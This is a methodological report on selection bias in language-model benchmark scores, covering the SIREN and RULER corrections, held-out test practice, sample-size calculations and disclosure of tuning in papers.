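The weights come from the softmax function. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ (tau) is a temperature that the researchers set. A low temperature gives almost all the weight to the highest-scoring candidate, while a high one spreads it almost evenly. The weighted average can be read as the expected accuracy of a candidate picked at random, with the weights as probabilities.

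The weights are meant to make confidence intervals reliable. When two prompts are nearly tied, one item can change which prompt wins, and the usual mathematics can't handle this jump. In simulations with two similar candidates, 95% intervals based on picking the winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on soft weights.

SIREN computes the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights or resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary. Each item can affect the result through the held-out scores and through the weights. SIREN adds up both effects across all ten splits, multiplies each item's total by a random number, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the final score changes. Within each repetition, an item has the same random number in every split, so the calculation accounts for its reuse.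 This method avoids rerunning the search, and in one test it was about 38 times faster than resampling the items and repeating all the splits.

SIREN still requires labelled items. In the simulations with ten candidates, the interval extended about 6.5 points either side of the estimate with a pool of 100 items, and about 1.9 points with 1,000.

#### The MMLU-Pro experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models with random search and the DSPy optimizer MIPROv2, at four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. This gave 176 combinations of subject, method, model and budget. Each search used 100 questions. Random search kept ten candidates and MIPROv2 kept six. The separate pools had 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions.

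They compared four ways of reporting a score: the best score on the whole pool, a single split, the average of ten splits with the top candidate chosen each time, and SIREN. Their reference value was the average of SIREN's own weighting rule over 100,000 random divisions of the pool. The table shows each method's average difference from this reference in percentage points.

| Subject and search | Best score | One split | Ten splits | SIREN |
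|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, MIPROv2 | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, MIPROv2 | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

On these figures, reporting the best score overstates accuracy by 1.0 to 3.1 points, while SIREN's estimate is almost exactly right. In 167 of the 176 cases, SIREN also matched the reference on whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, compared with 109 for the best score.

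#### How much of the difference is selection bias?

The reference is a poor standard for judging the best score, because it describes a different way of using the shortlist. The main experiments set the temperature to 1, which is very high for scores between 0 and 1. If two prompts score 0.30 and 0.35, their weights are

exp(0.30) / (exp(0.30) + exp(0.35)) ≈ 0.49 and exp(0.35) / (exp(0.30) + exp(0.35)) ≈ 0.51

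The weighted average is 32.6%, barely above the plain average of 32.5%. If 0.30 and 0.35 were the exact true accuracies, a team that used the better prompt would be correct to report 35%, but the table would still show that score as 2.4 points too high. At a temperature of 0.01, the better prompt would get 99% of the weight.

One result shows how large this effect can be. After the smallest random search for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, the best prompt scored 32.4% and the reference was 21.3%. Luck can't explain most of that 11-point gap, because with 1,251 questions the best-of-K formula gives an inflation of only about 2 points for ten equally good prompts, even if their errors are independent. The single split, which scored the winning prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it, also gave 30.4%. The shortlist evidently contained some very bad prompts that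 pulled the reference down. The default prompt scored 32.5%, almost the same as the best tuned prompt, but a team judging by the reference would have concluded that tuning had lowered the score by 11 points.

An appendix to the paper compares the ways of reporting more fairly by measuring each against its own target. For example, the target for the best score is the average accuracy of the candidate that would win on a new draw of questions. The table compares the average size of the errors and how many times each way of reporting led to the correct verdict on whether tuning helped.

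| Reported score | Error against the shared reference | Error against its own target | Correct verdicts, shared reference | Correct verdicts, own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 1.85 points | 0.22 points | 109 of 176 | 165 of 176 |
| One split | 1.67 | 1.28 | 121 | 126 |
| Ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 | 135 | 148 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 167 | 165 |

When each score is compared with the quantity it is meant to estimate, the best score does about as well as SIREN. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two comparisons answer different questions.

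The estimate of 0.22 points probably leaves out much of the winner's curse, however, because the appendix resamples the same questions and treats each prompt's average over them as its true accuracy. If the winning prompt happened to suit these 1,251 questions, that average contains the same luck as the reported score. For ten equally good prompts with 30% of the error variance specific to each, the formula gives an inflation of about 1.1 points on pools of this size, and less if the prompts really differ. The true bias from reporting the best score was probably below that, and well short of 3 points.

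The MMLU-Pro experiments don't show that ordinary reporting exaggerates results by up to 3 points. The paper's simulations support its warning about selection, because all the simulated candidates were equally good and the choice of target made no difference. When one side had 50 identical candidates and the other had three, reporting the best scores inflated the larger side's score by 4.0 points and made it the winner 94% of the time. SIREN's estimates stayed within 0.3 points of the true values.

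#### Comparing SIREN with full reruns

Zhang and colleagues also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation for one model, Qwen3-8B, on the law questions. The nested cross-validation required 20 complete searches, four in each of five folds. The prompts returned by these searches averaged 32.4% on the held-out questions. SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%, while applying its weighting rule to the held-out questions gave 32.0%. The estimates are close, but a score of about 32% on 1,101 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the experiment couldn't have detected a small bias.

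Another experiment tested whether one search can replace many. The researchers ran ten searches, two on each of five development samples, and compared the average accuracy of the returned prompts with the accuracy of SIREN's weighted rule in a single run. The single run's accuracy was 0.47 points lower, with a 95% interval from 2.98 points lower to 1.89 points higher. Doubling the number of searches on the same five samples hardly narrowed the interval. Repeating a search shows how much its random choices affect the result, but it can't replace new labelled items.

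At its default temperature, SIREN estimates the performance of a nearly random choice from the shortlist, so the default may not suit a team that intends to use its best prompt. The team could set a much lower temperature, but the intervals may then be less reliable when prompts are nearly tied. To estimate the average performance of the search, it would still need to run the whole search several times.

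### RULER

A company choosing among existing models usually has no search to rerun, but it may have a public table showing which tasks each model solved. Xu and colleagues developed RULER to correct leaderboard scores using only such a table. Unlike the Ladder, which limits how much information competitors can extract while a leaderboard is running, RULER estimates afterwards how much luck contributed to the top scores.

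Its bootstrap simulates the selection on smaller versions of the benchmark. From the N tasks in the table, it draws m = N^0.9 tasks at random, with repeats allowed. For 500 tasks, m is 268.

1. RULER ranks all the models on the 268 tasks and finds the winner.
2. It subtracts the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the 268. The difference shows how much the winner benefited from this particular draw.
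3. It repeats this 5,000 times and averages the differences.
4. It multiplies the average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because there is less noise with 500 tasks than with 268. The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score.

The same procedure gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for models that tend to fail on the same tasks. The best-of-K formula needs assumptions about how good the candidates are and how their errors are related, while RULER estimates the effect from the data.

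An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. It treats the gaps between models in the original table as real, although some of them are due to luck. As a result, the original leader ranks first in too many of the draws, and the estimated inflation is too small. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger relative to these gaps.

#### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of correcting the winner's score on simulated leaderboards, where they knew every model's true accuracy. They based the leaderboards on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. One of the methods, empirical Bayes, pulls every score towards the average.

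| Correction | Average error of the winner's score | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| RULER | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | +0.06 | 1.64 |

RULER removed about 85% of the bias, but only about a fifth of the typical error. Its adjustment is an average for whichever model finishes first, so it doesn't account for whether the current leader was luckier or unluckier than usual. Finding that out requires new tasks. Repeated half-splits removed even more of the bias, but their adjustments varied more from one leaderboard to another.

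In a test on real data, the researchers split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring them on the other. Across the benchmarks, RULER reduced the average size of the bias in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

RULER can also overcorrect when the leader is far ahead. In a simulation of two models 10 points apart, selection inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18. The half-split test shows the same problem on the telecom tasks of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The leader's score was 0.22 points too high before the correction and 0.41 too low afterwards.

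#### What it changes on real leaderboards

On the full versions of the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which had 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which had 50. It exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues collected data from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when its leaderboard had 173 entries. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and RULER lowered both to 78.3%. That 0.9-point reduction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025.

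RULER also uses its draws to estimate how secure each entry's rank is. For each of the two leaders, the middle 80% of its ranks ran from first to sixth. The method then groups neighbouring entries into a tier if their ranges all have at least one rank in common. The leading tier had 13 entries, whose ranges all included sixth place.

The size of this tier depends heavily on the method's settings. It grows to 24 entries if the ranges cover 95% of the ranks instead of 80%. When the researchers assumed that tasks from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together, the tier shrank to four entries, but the adjustment to the top score barely changed (1.16 points instead of 1.12, before averaging over the tie). The 0.9-point correction is therefore a firmer result than the claim that 13 entries are indistinguishable.

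### Errors that remain after correction

RULER can correct only for selection among the results in the table. If a company tried ten harnesses on the 500 tasks and submitted only the best result, the table has one row for that company instead of ten. The submitted score may already be inflated, and resampling the tasks won't reveal this.

Incomplete logs cause the same difficulty within a single study. If the word-problem team tried 100 prompts but recorded only the last sixteen, a correction for sixteen candidates would subtract too little. Splitting the problems solves this only if the team never tested the abandoned prompts on the half used for scoring. If the team dropped an idea because of its results on all 200 problems, the scoring half also influenced the choice.

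Contaminated items inflate the scores on both halves of a split. A model that memorised the answers during training will do well on the problems used to choose a prompt and on those set aside, so the two scores can match and both be far too high. Related items cause a milder version of this. If two word problems differ only in their names and numbers, a random split may put one in each half, and a prompt tailored to the first will also do well on the second. The team can keep related problems in the same half when it splits the data, but it can't correct for them afterwards without knowing which ones are related.

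Correcting the scores also can't make up for an under-tuned baseline. If the team tried sixteen restating prompts and only four plain ones, it has to try twelve more plain prompts to find out how good the plain method could be.

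## How should held-out test data be kept, sized and reported?

A team can avoid most of these corrections by setting its test items aside before writing its first prompt. Official advice on how to do this is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and gives more detailed advice on tuning. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses.

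Its position on selection is clear. Anyone who adjusts prompts or settings should do so on different data from the data behind the final results, and failing to do this is "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". (Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do.)

### Step 1: Fix the question and the splits

Suppose the team now has 1,200 labelled word problems. Before tuning anything, it writes down which methods it will compare, how it will score them and how large a gain would matter.

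Fang and colleagues advise deciding in advance how closely a model must agree with human labels, based on what the labels are needed for, and rewriting the prompt only until the model reaches that level. In their example about students' study goals, agreement among four expert annotators was above 0.85, so the researchers thought it reasonable to expect about the same from the model.

Researchers in many fields call this kind of advance planning preregistration. The International Network considers it best practice, and recommends that evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up the model. Leech and colleagues also recommend it, and point out that it suits evaluation better than model design, which is too chaotic to plan in full.

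Next, the team divides its problems. The International Network suggests starting with three non-overlapping sets: two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The team instead keeps only 200 problems for validation and 1,000 for testing, because it wants to detect a gain of about 2 points.

The division between tuning and test data should be hard to change afterwards. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, studied whether differently worded prompts extract the same facts from hospital discharge summaries. Murin drew separate samples at random within each diagnostic category and saved a list of the admissions in each sample. Every list had a SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the list. The first 200 notes were for early prompt revisions, another 150 for an automatic search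 that rewrote one of the prompts, and another 150 for a single final check.

If a team publishes the list's hash before tuning, readers can confirm that the list hasn't changed, but not that nobody looked at the items. A simple safeguard is to give the test labels to a colleague who isn't working on the method.

### Step 2: Log every candidate

The International Network tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. Without this record, readers can't tell whether a prompt was chosen from three candidates or a hundred. The Network also recommends labelling each log as coming from a debugging run, a development run or the final test.

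The easiest way to keep a complete log is to have the scoring program add a row every time it runs, so nobody has to decide whether an abandoned idea counts as a candidate. Each row should record the method, the exact prompt and settings, the model version, the items, and the result on every item as well as the average. The same log should include the baseline's candidates.

### Step 3: Freeze every choice on both sides

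Once the team has tuned both methods under equal access, it freezes the prompts, the worked examples, the model version, the temperature and the number of attempts per problem. It also freezes the code that extracts the answer and the rule for handling failed runs, because changing either can favour one method.

If a second model grades the answers, its instructions have to be final too. The International Network accepts that evaluators may need to refine a grading rubric after seeing early outputs, but they can do this on the tuning items. It also warns that companies hosting the same model may offer different context lengths or numerical precision, so the choice of provider is part of the configuration.

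Most bugs should be found before the test. The Network recommends doing small trial runs and comparing results on the exploratory items with published scores to check that the model works properly.

Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, trained a model to write drawing code that reproduces an image. They collected 1,095 new examples from 2026 onward for the evaluation, used 150 to choose a checkpoint, and reserved the other 945 for the final scores.

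### Step 4: Score once and compare item by item

The team now runs both frozen prompts on all 1,000 test problems. Suppose the restating prompt solves 625 and the plain one solves 600. To find the uncertainty in the 2.5-point gain, the team needs to know how often the prompts disagreed. Suppose only the restating prompt was right on 70 problems, and only the plain one was right on 45. If d is the share of problems on which exactly one prompt was right and Δ is the difference in accuracy, then

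standard error of the difference = √((d − Δ²)/n) = √((0.115 − 0.025²)/1,000) ≈ 1.07 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 4.6 points, so the restating prompt is probably better, though perhaps not by much. If the team had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of problems, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points and the interval would have run from −1.8 to 6.8. A paper that reports only two accuracies and their separate error bars therefore leaves out the information readers need to compute the narrower interval.

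Sometimes a reader can still work out an upper limit on the standard error of a gain. In the study by Tian and colleagues, the new method's code ran successfully on 92.70% of the 945 test examples, compared with 88.25% for a model that had continued with ordinary training. The two models therefore failed on 69 and 111 examples. They could disagree on at most 180, if they never failed on the same example, and the standard error would then be 1.4 points. The gain of about 4.5 points is more than three times that limit.

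This calculation covers the luck of which examples were in the test set but not luck in training, since measuring that would require several training runs of each method. The comparison also seems to have given the new method slightly more tuning, because Tian and colleagues used the 150 development examples to choose its checkpoint and then trained the baseline for the same number of extra iterations.

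When a model's answers vary from run to run, the team can run each problem several times and average its scores before comparing the methods. The team should calculate the standard error from these per-problem averages, so five runs on 1,000 problems give a sample size of 1,000, not 5,000.

### If the test result prompts a change

Suppose the gain is only half a point, and the team suspects a fault. If the provider's server timed out, or the program misread answers containing commas, the team should fix the fault, run both methods again and disclose the rerun. It should look for such faults just as carefully when it likes the result. Otherwise it will tend to rerun only the tests that went badly.

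If the team reads the test errors and then changes the prompt, for example by adding another line about units, the 1,000 problems become validation items for the new version. The team should still report the first result as the test result. It can score the new version on fresh problems, or report its score on the old ones and state that the earlier test influenced the new prompt. Murin followed the strictest rule and made no changes to the prompts, the output format or the settings after seeing the holdout results.

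Leech and colleagues call further tuning after a test "over-hyping". One extra attempt inflates the score only slightly if the test set is large. With 1,000 problems and the earlier assumptions (60% accuracy, and 30% of the error variance specific to each prompt), choosing the higher-scoring of two equally good versions inflates its score by about 0.5 points. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten inflates it by about 1.3 points. Rewriting the prompt to fix particular test errors could add more.

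A team that expects to revise its method can divide the test set in advance, using 500 problems now and keeping 500 for the next version. Each test then has a standard error about 40% larger than a single test on all 1,000 problems would have.

### How many test items are enough?

The formula for the standard error also gives the size of test set needed. If the team wants the gain to equal two standard errors, it needs approximately

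n = 4d/Δ²

If two prompts disagree on 10% of problems, detecting a 2-point gain takes 4 × 0.10/0.02² = 1,000 problems. If they disagree on 20%, it takes 2,000. The team can estimate the disagreement rate from its validation log.

These numbers are a minimum. When the true gain is exactly 2 points, the measured gain will fall below 2 points about half the time, so a test of this size has only about a 50% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the 4 in the formula becomes 7.85, which raises the number of problems needed to about 2,000 or 3,900. The International Network recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of items.

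Many well-known benchmarks are smaller than this. The table shows the smallest measured difference that reaches two standard errors. A real difference needs to be about 1.4 times that size to have an 80% chance of being detected.

| Benchmark | Items | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 | 7.1 points | 10.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
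| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| MMLU test set | 14,042 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

One year's two AIME exams have 30 problems in total, so two models that disagree on 10% of them differ on only three. Even if the same model solves all three, the difference in accuracy is less than two standard errors.

A small benchmark can leave a difference of several percentage points uncertain. In *Pro2 Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran their research agent on MLE-bench's 75 contests once with a 24-hour limit and once with a 48-hour limit. It won medals in 53 contests with the shorter limit and 57 with the longer one. They take this increase, from 70.7% to 76.0%, as a sign that the agent continues to win more medals when given more time. That may be true, but even in the best case for their claim, where the longer run won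 all the same medals plus four more, the runs differ on only four contests. If the time limit made no difference, all four would favor the same run one time in eight.

Percentage rules are also less useful for small benchmarks. Setting aside 20–30% of SWE-bench Verified leaves 100 to 150 test tasks, and even if two systems disagree on only 10% of tasks, a difference has to be at least 5 points to reach two standard errors. To have 1,000 test items under the same rule, a team would need between 3,300 and 5,000 items. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share, which is also true of the test set.

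Better statistical analysis can help a little, but it can't make 30 problems as informative as 1,000. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST analysed 22 frontier models' results on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. It used generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can estimate the difficulty of each item, and found that in many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

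### When a benchmark has only one public split

If a benchmark has no separate validation set, the International Network tells evaluators to make their own splits and explain how they allocated the items. If half of HumanEval is used as the test set, the scores of two prompts that disagree on 10% of its problems would need to differ by about 7 points to reach two standard errors.

Tuning on other data is often better. The team could write its own programming problems, or use a similar dataset, and keep all 164 HumanEval problems for the test. The prompts it chooses may suit HumanEval slightly less well, but that affects both methods and doesn't inflate either score. If no suitable data exist, the team can choose one prompt per method in advance and skip tuning.

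If the team has to divide the benchmark, it should publish the list of test items and rerun the baseline on them, because published baseline scores usually cover the whole benchmark and the test half may be easier or harder. If the test half is too small to be useful, the remaining option is to use all the items for both selection and testing, apply one of the statistical corrections, and label the result as a corrected selection score.

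With any public benchmark, the team should also say whether it has worked on the same items before.

### How benchmark owners protect test data

Some benchmark owners keep the test items on their own computers. NIST is setting up such a service, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Developers submit a model, NIST runs it on data the developers haven't seen, and the results appear on a public website. NIST's *FAQs* give summer 2026 as the start of testing, with tasks on quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Overview & Road Map* gives hundreds of tasks, datasets or subject areas as the eventual goal. For now, NIST warns developers not to expect similar results on new tasks, because AITE has so few tasks.

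OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) depends much more on trust. Kaggle doesn't provide the hidden test sets from its old contests, so OpenAI supplies scripts that split each contest's public training data into new training and test sets. It also supplies the grading scripts, so anyone who installs the benchmark can grade an agent's work as often as they like.

The main protection is to exclude submissions that used feedback from the test set. Chen and colleagues say that the official leaderboard does this, and they follow the same policy in their own comparison. The rule should cover agents that stop when the grading script reports a medal, as well as searches that try to maximise the test score, because stopping this way also uses the test set to choose the final solution.

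Such a rule is hard to enforce when teams don't publish their code. It can even penalise honesty, since a team may keep its place by not disclosing that it used test feedback. Technical barriers are more reliable. Chen and colleagues' agent must get its validation scores from a separate grading service and can't open the file of correct answers. An independent organisation could run the final test in the same way.

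Test set owners can also limit what developers learn from test scores. Kaggle usually restricts how many entries a team can submit each day, and the Ladder algorithm reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. Owners can also keep collecting new items, as Chatbot Arena does with votes. New items also help with contamination, because a model can't have trained on problems written after its training ended.

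#### The costs of secrecy

Hiding the test items doesn't prevent selection leakage if developers can submit repeatedly. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good models in a hidden test of 500 items and advertises the best score. Under the earlier assumptions, that score will be about 1.8 points too high, even though the developer has never seen a question. Leech and colleagues also describe a more serious abuse, the "thieved test", in which someone obtains the private answers, for instance by inferring them from the scores of many submissions.

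Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. Leech and colleagues cite errors in more than 9% of MMLU's questions, and in 57% of those on virology. Outside researchers can check public questions, but they have to trust the owner of a hidden benchmark to check its questions and to treat every developer alike. Leech and colleagues list private benchmarks as a defence against questionable practices, but they also list "closed evaluation" as a practice that makes research harder to reproduce.

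A partial solution is to publish a random sample of the items and remove it from the test. Outsiders can then estimate how many of the remaining items are faulty.

A private test set can also leak during use. To score a commercial model, the evaluator normally has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Leech and colleagues call it "user contamination" when a developer trains on test questions that arrived in users' prompts. The answers stay private, but the questions may no longer be new to the next version of the model.

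### What papers have to disclose

Conference checklists already cover part of this procedure. Authors submitting to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, must state whether their paper specifies the data splits and explains how the hyperparameters were chosen. They also answer questions about error bars and computing resources, and are instructed to disclose whether preliminary or failed experiments used additional compute. The checklist for ACL conferences, the main venues for language processing research, covers the hyperparameter search and whether a reported result is a maximum, an average or a single run.

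Neither checklist includes a direct question about whether the items used for the reported score were also used to select the winner. The original 200-problem study could have included honest answers to every question and still reported two selection scores.

Leech and colleagues' names for common abuses are useful for deciding what else to disclose.

| Name | What the researcher does | What would reveal it |
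|---|---|---|
| Prompt hacking | Picks the best prompt strategy after seeing the results | The number of prompts tried and the items used to choose |
| Baseline nerfing | Tunes the baseline less | The search budget for each method |
| Over-hyping | Continues tuning after the test | The number and dates of test runs |
| Subset hacking | Changes the selection of items until the method wins | A list of test items fixed before tuning |
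| Golden seed | Tries many random seeds and keeps the best | The number of seeds and their average score |
| Point scores | Reports a single run without error bars | The number of runs and a confidence interval |
| File drawer | Leaves out unfavourable benchmarks | A list of planned benchmarks |

Leech and colleagues point out that supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages, which few readers can analyse. A paper should therefore give the most important numbers in a short statement and put the complete log online.

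### A reporting template

Authors can copy the following statement and fill in the blanks for each main comparison.

- **Data.** We used ___ validation items and ___ test items from ___. We fixed the split on ___, before tuning began. The item lists are at ___. We had previously used these items for ___.
- **Tuning.** We tried ___ candidates for our method and ___ for the baseline, including abandoned ideas and failed runs. The searches used ___ and ___ evaluations, and ___ and ___ tokens or GPU-hours. We read individual errors when tuning ___. The full log is at ___.
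- **Final choices.** We selected each winner by ___. We froze the prompts, settings, model versions, harnesses and scoring code on ___.
- **Test runs.** We ran our method on the test set ___ times and the baseline ___ times. After the first run, we changed ___ because ___.
- **Result.** On the test set, our method scored ___% and the baseline scored ___%. Only our method was correct on ___ items, and only the baseline was correct on ___. The difference was ___ points, with a 95% confidence interval from ___ to ___.
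- **Uncertainty.** The interval accounts for variation between test items and ___. It does not account for ___.
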